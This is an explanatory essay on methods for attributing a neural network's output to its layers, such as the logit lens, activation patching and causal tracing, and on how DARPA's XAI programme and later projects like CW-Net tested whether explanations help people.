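Many current models use a rescaling step called RMSNorm, which divides the running total by its root mean square, a measure of how large its numbers are. RMSNorm also applies learned weights, which researchers can merge with the word weights. In the example, the final total is (2.5, 0.5). Its root mean square is √((2.5² + 0.5²)/2), or about 1.80, so the gap becomes 2.0/1.80 = 1.11. If every term is also divided by 1.80, the terms still add up to the gap, and layer three's contribution becomes 0.28.

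However, the divisor, 1.80, depends on every layer. Without layer three, the total would be (1.8, 0.3), its root mean square would be 1.29, and the gap would be 1.5/1.29 = 1.16. Removing layer three therefore slightly widens the gap, even though its term in the sum is positive. The smaller a layer's addition is compared with the running total, the less it affects the divisor.

*CoRect* (2026) treats the rescaling as approximately linear and describes the resulting sum over layers as an approximation. This approximation is reasonable for describing one finished run, but less reliable for predicting what the model would do with a layer missing.

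### Reading the running total early

The logit lens applies the model's final rescaling and word weights to the running total after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. In the example, the lens gives a gap of −0.63 after layer one, which puts "Rome" ahead, and a gap of 1.16 after layer two. These values differ from the last column of the table because the lens rescales each total by its own size.

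Running the lens on every layer produces a sequence of provisional answers. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), these tend to start spread over many words and narrow to fewer in the later layers. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) describes the lens as showing what the model "knows" at a layer, independently of later layers. The calculation leaves out the later layers' additions, but it still relies on word weights that were fitted to the final total during training.

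An early layer may store the same information in a different form. Suppose it stores evidence for "Paris" in the second number, and a later layer moves that evidence to the first. The lens would output "Rome" after the early layer, although the model had never favoured Rome.

The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, tries to correct this. For each layer, it learns a translation of the running total before applying the word weights:

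translated total = A × running total + b

A is a grid of weights and b is a list of constants. In the example, A could swap the two numbers back. Training adjusts A and b to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final answer. *What do your logits know?* reports that the tuned lens gives better-calibrated predictions for intermediate layers, meaning its probabilities are more reliable.

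But a translation trained to predict the final answer can rely on information that the model itself doesn't use. The plain logit lens avoids this problem because it isn't trained, but it is more likely to give misleading results for early layers.

DARPA's public description of AI Quantified, its programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, claims credit for neither lens.

### Contributions through later layers

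Layer one's −0.5 in the table is only its direct contribution. Suppose its main job is to mark the Eiffel Tower as a French landmark. The mark doesn't favour "Paris" by itself, but layer two reads it and adds 1.8 to the gap. If a researcher removes layer one's output, layer two finds no mark and adds only 0.1. Ignoring the rescaling, and supposing that layer three still adds 0.5, the gap falls to:

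0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8

Layer one's total contribution is therefore 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 in favour of "Paris", although its direct contribution was negative. The difference of 1.7 reached the answer through layer two.

Total contributions no longer add up to the answer. Removing layer two alone lowers the gap by 1.8, which includes the same 1.7, so adding the two layers' totals would count that 1.7 twice. In general, scores cannot both include effects through later layers and add up to the answer.

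### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching measures total contributions without setting anything to zero. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and lets the later layers recompute. For example, the prompts could be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". If copying layer one's output from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run changes the answer to "Rome", that output carried information that distinguished the two landmarks.

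The results of swapping depend on the choice of prompts. Both prompts name a landmark, so any activation that represents only "this is a landmark" would be the same in both runs, and swapping it would have no effect even though it could be essential to the answer. Although the copied activations come from a real prompt, combining them with the rest of another run can produce a state that no real prompt would cause.

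In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used causal tracing, a three-step form of patching, to study how language models recall facts.

1. Run the model on a factual prompt and save the activations, along with the probability of the correct answer.
2. Add random noise to the starting lists for the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and run the model again. The probability of the correct answer falls.
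3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved running total for one word after one layer. Let the later layers recompute, and see how much of the probability returns.

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.90 in the first run, 0.10 with noise and 0.50 after the restoration. Restoring that one total has recovered 0.40 of the 0.80 that the noise removed. Repeating this for every word and layer shows where restoration helps. Meng and his co-authors found that it helped especially in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject.

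The layer with the largest effect may not have supplied the fact. The running total after layer 15 contains everything that the first 15 layers added for that word, so restoring it restores the output of all 15. The team therefore also restored the feedforward and attention outputs separately. Hase and colleagues found that even a correct location may be the wrong place to edit a fact.

Restoring activations can reveal backup units that removing one unit at a time does not. With the two stripe units from the first section, removing either one leaves the score at 1. But if both start switched off, restoring either one raises the score from 0 to 1, so both appear important. The opposite happens when an answer needs both units, as in y = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). Removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, but restoring only one leaves it at 0.

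### Early layers that steer later ones

In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) used patching to test whether early layers decide what later layers look for. They trained small transformers on prompts of example inputs and outputs linked by a hidden rule. The models had to work out the rule and predict the output for a new input.

The researchers arranged 256 possible rules in a tree with eight levels of two-way branches, where branches further down make less difference to the rule. Each layer of their deep model could take one measurement of the examples. A good strategy is to find out which side of the first branch the rule is on, then do the same at the next branch on that side, and so on down the tree.

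In a one-layer model with the same number of measurements, they must all be fixed in advance. One measurement can combine all the branches at a level, but this weakens the signal. Only one of the third level's four branches matters for a given rule, so the combined signal is √4 = 2 times weaker than a direct measurement of that branch, with the same noise. With Raj and Reddy's settings, noise limits this fixed plan to about 2.8 levels, compared with 5.6 for the step-by-step strategy.

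The trained deep model beat the best fixed plan the researchers could find but did worse than the theory's step-by-step strategy. When the rules followed a multidimensional bell curve instead of a tree, the extra layers gave no advantage. In that case, the result of one measurement doesn't change which measurement is most useful next.

For the patching test, Raj and Reddy ran an eight-layer model on a donor prompt and recorded its keys, the numbers that set what each layer measures. They then ran the model on a target prompt, using the donor's keys in every layer from a chosen point onwards. The error was large when the two rules diverged at an early branch and the swap began at an early layer. This did not happen when the rules were close together or the swap began late.

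This is good evidence that the later layers' measurements suit the particular rule the model is following. If those layers used the same measurements for every prompt, the swap would have done little harm. The test replaces the keys in all the later layers at once, so it doesn't measure any single layer's total contribution. The effect also appeared in a more conventional version of the same kind of transformer.

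The research had support from NTT Research, Coefficient Giving and Princeton, and the acknowledgements name no DARPA award.

### AI Quantified and the theory of layers

Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes how one group of teams in AI Quantified develops mathematical theories that predict a transformer's outputs with formal guarantees. Kitware, a software company that was also a partner on Berkeley's XAI team, has a $3.7 million contract to test those predictions on large datasets and full-scale models.

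In *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA criticises current testing for resembling a quiz given to a person, and argues that there is no reason to expect the same answers after even a simple rewording of the questions. A theory of what the layers compute could help predict which rewordings change the answers. But a theory could also put limits on a model's outputs without attributing any part of them to individual layers, so not everything the programme funds will explain what the layers do.

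*Combining theory and benchmarks*, Patrick Shafto's abstract for a keynote on the programme's first year, mentions "promising avenues" but no results. None of these accounts lists the theory teams' papers, so it is hard to tell what DARPA's funding has produced. There is no firm evidence that AI Quantified funded either of the next two results, but both address what a transformer gains from having more layers.

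*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analysed simplified transformers on a task like Raj and Reddy's. Extra layers helped a great deal when the statistical pattern of the inputs changed between prompts, even with unlimited examples. When the pattern stayed the same, they helped only if the prompt contained a limited number of examples. The work comes from Harvard, and DARPA support for it is unconfirmed.

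Raj and Reddy explain a related result by treating each layer as one step of correction. Suppose the model has to estimate two quantities, and one step removes all the error in the first but only 20% of the error in the second. If this is true of every prompt, a single layer can learn to take a step five times larger for the second quantity. If the quantity that is corrected slowly differs from prompt to prompt, no fixed set of step sizes works for every prompt, and the model needs repeated corrections. Ten layers would leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the error in that quantity.

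In this example, the first layer removes 20% of the original error, the second 16% and the third 12.8%. The contributions add up to the total reduction in error, and they shrink with depth because each layer has less error left to correct. A small contribution from a late layer can therefore be part of the same process as a large one from an early layer.

In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) prove that some problems need a minimum number of layers. Their problems use strings of alternating runs of two letters. For example, "aabbba" has three runs (two a's, three b's and one a). They show that, for a class of transformers with limited numerical precision, a model with k + 1 layers can recognise strings with exactly k + 1 runs, but no model with k layers can.

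They also trained ordinary transformers on an easier version of the task, in which the model must identify which letters could come next. According to the theory, this version requires two fewer layers than there are runs. The table gives the percentage of strings on which the model was right at every position.

| Runs | Layers required | Accuracy with one layer too few | Accuracy with the required number |
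|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

The theory predicts the jump well up to 10 runs. At 12 runs, the model had enough layers in principle but often failed to learn the task. A model that, according to the theory, cannot solve the problem in general still scored a fairly good 75%, so the boundary is less sharp in practice.

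A problem that must be solved in sequential steps has no natural division of credit among layers. If it needs eight steps, a model with seven layers doesn't solve seven-eighths of it. The National Science Foundation supported the work, and the paper lists no DARPA award.

### Current large models

Researchers can compute the sum over layers for very large models if they have the weights. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how much each layer changes the running total in Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with about 70 billion weights. The size of the layers' additions relative to the total dropped sharply near the middle of the network and stayed much lower until the last few layers.

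A relative change can be small because the layer adds little or because the total is already large. An addition of size 3 is a relative change of 0.3 when the total has size 10, but only 0.1 when the total has size 30. The size also leaves out the direction of the change. One layer could make a large addition that favours "Paris" and "Rome" equally, while another settles the choice with a small one. The finding suggests that many later layers do less, but it doesn't show that the model could do without them.

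The study also compared the direction of each layer's addition with that of the running total, and found an abrupt change at about the same place. This suggests that the two halves of the network work differently. Finding out what each half does would take interventions such as patching.

The theory applies much less directly to current models than the measurements do. Raj and Reddy's theory leaves out softmax attention, the standard form, which lets a model retrieve information from particular words. They report, however, that trained models that used it also benefited from depth. Yang and colleagues' experiments covered only artificial strings, and their models had no built-in record of word order. A theory that predicts when an eight-layer model can follow a tree of rules may not help much in explaining how a much larger model answers an analyst's question.

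Researchers can compute the sum for the most capable commercial models only if the companies share activations and weights, and it is still unclear whether AI Forge teams will get them.

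## Whether the explanations helped people

The XAI programme was meant to help analysts and operators, so its evaluators judged an explanation by whether it helped the person reading it. Even a perfectly faithful account of a hidden layer would fail that test if nobody could use it.

### What the evaluators measured

One of the evaluators' four planned conditions gave people only partial explanations. This helps show which part of an explanation matters. If people do as well with a sentence alone as with a sentence and a heat map, the heat map adds nothing for that task.

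Gunning and Aha list four main kinds of measure, with the ability to correct the system's errors as "extra credit".

| Measure | What the evaluators wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How clear and useful users say the explanation is |
| Mental model | Whether users understand single decisions and the whole system, know its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do |
| Task performance | Whether users make better decisions with the explanation |
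| Appropriate trust | Whether users rely on the system when they should |

Appropriate trust is different from more trust. Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no answers, of which 80 are right. A user who accepts them all makes 20 mistakes. Explanations lead a second user to reject 15 of the wrong answers, along with 5 of the right ones. The second user makes 10 mistakes, five by accepting wrong answers and five by rejecting right ones. Because this user accepts fewer answers, the explanations might look like a failure in a survey that measured only how much people trusted the system.

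User satisfaction can also be misleading, because users can rate an explanation as clear as soon as they have read it. Finding out whether they understood it requires a test, such as asking them to predict what the system will do next. Users may readily like a short explanation that matches what they already believed but learn nothing from it. The programme's psychology team held that users have to explore how a system behaves, especially in borderline cases, before they can judge when to trust it. This exploration takes effort, and users may not enjoy it.

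### Watching an agent play a game

Oregon State, which led an XAI team, ran one of the more careful experiments. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether explanations helped 124 people understand a program that had learned to play a simple war game. The researchers excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. About 78% of participants had played similar games for at least ten hours.

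In the game, the agent controls a tank and has to attack one of four quarters of a map. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them when it or its allies are damaged. Before each attack, it estimates the future points from each option. The researchers had built it with a separate neural network for each of six kinds of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a town. It adds up the six estimates and picks the attack with the highest total:

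Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Suppose an agent is choosing between two attacks on a map. The first has an expected score of 100 points for destroying a fort and −30 for damaging a town, and the second has an expected score of 60 points with no losses. The agent chooses the first because its total is 70. People who see only the totals can't tell that the 70 includes a penalty for damaging a town.

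One explanation displayed these estimates as bars. The other was a set of heat maps. To make them, the researchers changed a property of an object on the map, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much an estimate changed. Participants saw the bars, the heat maps, both or neither. Both explanations came from the networks' inputs and outputs, so this experiment doesn't show whether explaining the hidden layers would have helped.

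Each participant watched the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted which quarter the agent would attack, then saw what it did, with an explanation if their group received one. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

Anderson and colleagues report significance tests but no standardised effect sizes. The last column gives approximate effect sizes calculated from their figures, assuming the groups compared were equal in size. Each effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

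| Comparison of description scores | p-value | Implied effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 | 0.74 |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 | 0.46 |
| Everyone who saw heat maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 | 0.31 |

Only people who saw both bars and heat maps did significantly better than people who saw no explanation. The effect of 0.74 is fairly large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with both explanations did better than about 77% of the people with neither. The evidence for heat maps is weaker, since a difference as large as the one observed would turn up about 9% of the time even if heat maps had no effect.

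The prediction results were less encouraging. No group became more accurate as the session went on, and the results varied greatly from one decision to the next. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, which left little room for explanations to help. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing.

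At three decisions, the people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the people with neither made the best. Some participants had tried to consider everything they had seen. At one of these decisions, people without explanations could reach the right answer by assuming that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. With six kinds of reward, four possible attacks and five kinds of heat map, the full explanation for a single decision could include 24 bars and 120 maps.

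The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. At every decision, their extra time was greater than that of the bars group and the heat-map group combined. Some complained that the display was confusing, but as a group they wrote better descriptions than the people with no explanations. The extra time studying the game may itself have improved their descriptions.

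Anderson and colleagues list the better descriptions among their surprising results, along with the finding that people needed entirely different kinds of explanation in different situations. The heat maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 participants who mentioned this had seen the maps. The bars helped people notice that the agent was trying to maximise its score. They also showed that it wrongly expected heavy penalties for damaging its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. The agent had learned to expect these penalties during training, when it sometimes attacked at random, and it still expected them after the random attacks stopped. Only eight people pointed out the flaw, all of them among the 60 or so who had seen the bars.

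The March 2019 version of the paper doesn't name a funder. DARPA probably supported the work, given Oregon State's role in the programme, but this is unconfirmed.

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people tried to predict the moves of a network that played Pac-Man. Heat maps that marked important objects helped them no more than plain screenshots did. This may be partly because anyone who understands Pac-Man can often guess a sensible next move, and the network often makes one. The researchers suggest that situations where such guesses fail would be a fairer test of the maps. The maps also didn't describe any hidden unit. It is unclear whether DARPA paid for the work.

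### What the programme's managers concluded

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) published a retrospective as the XAI programme ended. They were well informed but not independent. David Gunning and Matt Turek had each managed the programme, Eric Vorm had led the evaluation, and Yunyan Wang had advised DARPA as a contractor.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, did the experiments on their own, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Online studies are a cheap way to test many people, but the programme's intended users have different experience from online participants and different reasons for paying attention.

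The studies of these 12,700 people also do not form one large experiment, because the teams worked on different tasks. The evaluators had planned to use common test problems, but dropped the plan because they came to think that trying many approaches on many kinds of task was more valuable.

In the final year, the evaluators introduced an explanation scoring system. Despite its name, it scored the design of each user study, including the task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. A well-designed study could therefore score highly even if it found the explanations useless. Gunning and colleagues say the programme "demonstrated definitively" that careful design matters when testing explanations. This helps researchers, but it doesn't tell an analyst which explanation to use.

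Gunning and colleagues acknowledge some of the failures. The psychology team was supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the teams' results. This proved "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead. These helped in designing the experiments, but they couldn't be used to calculate how much a particular explanation would help. The program also didn't solve the problem of how to measure an explanation's effectiveness. Gunning and colleagues wanted measures that were well understood and easy for developers to use, which is close to what DARPA had asked for in 2016.

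They also found no single kind of explanation that suited everyone. A doctor, for example, would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. In 2021, an AI system that could adjust its explanations in this way was still far off. The most effective research teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in how people use computers, though researchers often had to be pushed to work outside their own fields.

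They had partly changed their minds about the supposed trade-off between accuracy and clarity. They report evidence that making a system explainable can improve its performance, and suggest this is because training a network to explain itself gives it more to learn from. For example, a network that must name a bird's beak and wing markings as well as its species gets more information from each picture than one that must name only the species. They say this may not always hold and that much work remains to find out when it does.

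The Berkeley team found that people trusted a system more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself. Gunning and colleagues call this result "intriguing" and expect users to prefer systems they can correct. As the example of the 100 answers shows, higher trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

The retrospective leaves largely open whether explanations of hidden layers helped people. It lists a detector that learned from very few examples. Researchers used Network Dissection to find the most important features, and people could then use those features to help the system classify images. This comes closer to testing an account of hidden units than Oregon State's game did, but Gunning and colleagues don't separate the effect of the unit labels from that of the rest of the system. Berkeley also planned to use answering questions about pictures as a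 test task, but Gunning and Aha give no results for it.

### Concepts from inside a self-driving car

A later project tested explanations that did come from a hidden layer. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) described the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, in a preprint, and *Nature* published a later version on 2 September 2026. CW-Net explains the decisions of a planner, the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses where the car goes next. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* outlines how CW-Net works.

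1. The planner turns data from cameras and laser sensors into an internal summary of the car's surroundings.
2. A concept classifier inserted in the middle of the planner reads this summary and estimates whether each of a set of named concepts applies, such as "close to cyclist". The researchers trained it on 130 million labelled driving scenes.
3. The last part of the planner has to use these estimates when it chooses a path.
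4. The car displays the concepts as it drives.

The researchers also trained the modified planner to imitate the original's decisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Momchil Tomov of Motional, which supplied the car, puts the difference in driving performance between CW-Net and leading planners at less than 1%, but doesn't say how the team measured it. The trade-off DARPA assumed therefore looks small here. But as with the game-playing networks that Koul and colleagues modified, the explanation applies only to the new planner.

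The team drove the car on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, so the driver's explanation was wrong. CW-Net's display had shown "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle.

In the second, more worrying case, the car always stopped for a cyclist, so the driver reasonably believed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. CW-Net showed that it wasn't. According to MIT AeroAstro, the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because a separate emergency system braked when it got too close. After seeing the display, the driver trusted the planner less and became more careful around the cyclist. Tomov reports that later analysis confirmed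 the caution was justified.

These cases show what such an explanation can do, but there are too few of them to measure how often it helps. In the 2024 preprint, Kenny and colleagues also report an online experiment with 120 people and an effect of d = 1.58. If that figure compares two groups whose scores follow bell curves, the average person with explanations did better than about 94% of the people without them. The effect is about twice the one implied by Oregon State's descriptions, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. MIT AeroAstro says the online studies for the published version used real driving situations from Las Vegas, and the explanations significantly improved people's predictions. It gives no sample sizes, and the published figures may differ from those in the preprint.

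Explanations may improve people's predictions less with a better planner that rarely does anything surprising. Motional used an earlier, experimental planner that, by Tomov's account, had "notable gaps" for CW-Net to explain. According to The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the researchers acknowledge that they tested few scenarios and only one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to read the concept probabilities. A driver may have only a second or two to decide, while people in Oregon State's experiment had eight minutes for most decisions.

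The researchers call CW-Net "causally faithful" because the concept estimates affect the car's path. This is an advantage over a sentence written by a second network, but it doesn't ensure that the number labelled "close to cyclist" means that a cyclist is close. If the classifier confuses cyclists with pedestrians, the display will name the wrong concept even though the number behind it did affect the car. Such mislabelling is a practical concern because the preprint's results for concept accuracy were weak. In one of its three road cases, the team also used a less faithful version in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner.

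Motional, which has a commercial interest in the result, employed seven of the *Nature* paper's nine authors. Neither the preprint nor the accounts from MIT and Motional name a funder, so there is no evidence that DARPA paid for CW-Net.

### Helpful explanations can be false

Before seeing CW-Net's display, the driver thought the car stopped for cyclists because the planner had noticed them. This explanation was false, but it predicted every stop correctly, so it would have scored perfectly in a user study made up of ordinary encounters with cyclists. The mistake would matter only when the emergency system failed or braked too late, and a study might never include such a case.

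An accurate explanation can also fail to help people. The bars in Oregon State's game accurately showed the agent's excessive aversion to hurting its allies, but about seven in eight of the people who saw them didn't mention it. At some decisions, people did better without any explanation. Such a result can show that an explanation was too complicated for its users, but it isn't evidence that the explanation was inaccurate.

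People can also be satisfied with an explanation that nobody could prove wrong. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used heat maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. The same heat map can fit several explanations of how an agent plays, as with the Pong machine's map of the ball.

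Atrey and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst proposed turning heat-map explanations of a game-playing agent into predictions and testing them by changing the game. For instance, if the agent is supposed to be following the ball, a researcher can move only the ball and see whether the agent responds. The team tried this on Atari games with three kinds of heat map and concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behavior than for explaining it. DARPA's support for this paper is unconfirmed.

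A user study could get closer to testing faithfulness by showing some people the real explanations and others equally neat but false ones, taken from a different network. Suppose people predict the system's behaviour correctly 50% of the time with no explanation, 70% with the real one and 68% with the false one. Real explanations would appear to help by 20 points, but 18 of those points would come from something other than their accuracy, such as the extra time people spent thinking about the task. The programme's four conditions did not include this comparison. Even if the gap between real and false explanations were large, researchers would have to intervene on the network to check whether the real ones had identified the right hidden units.
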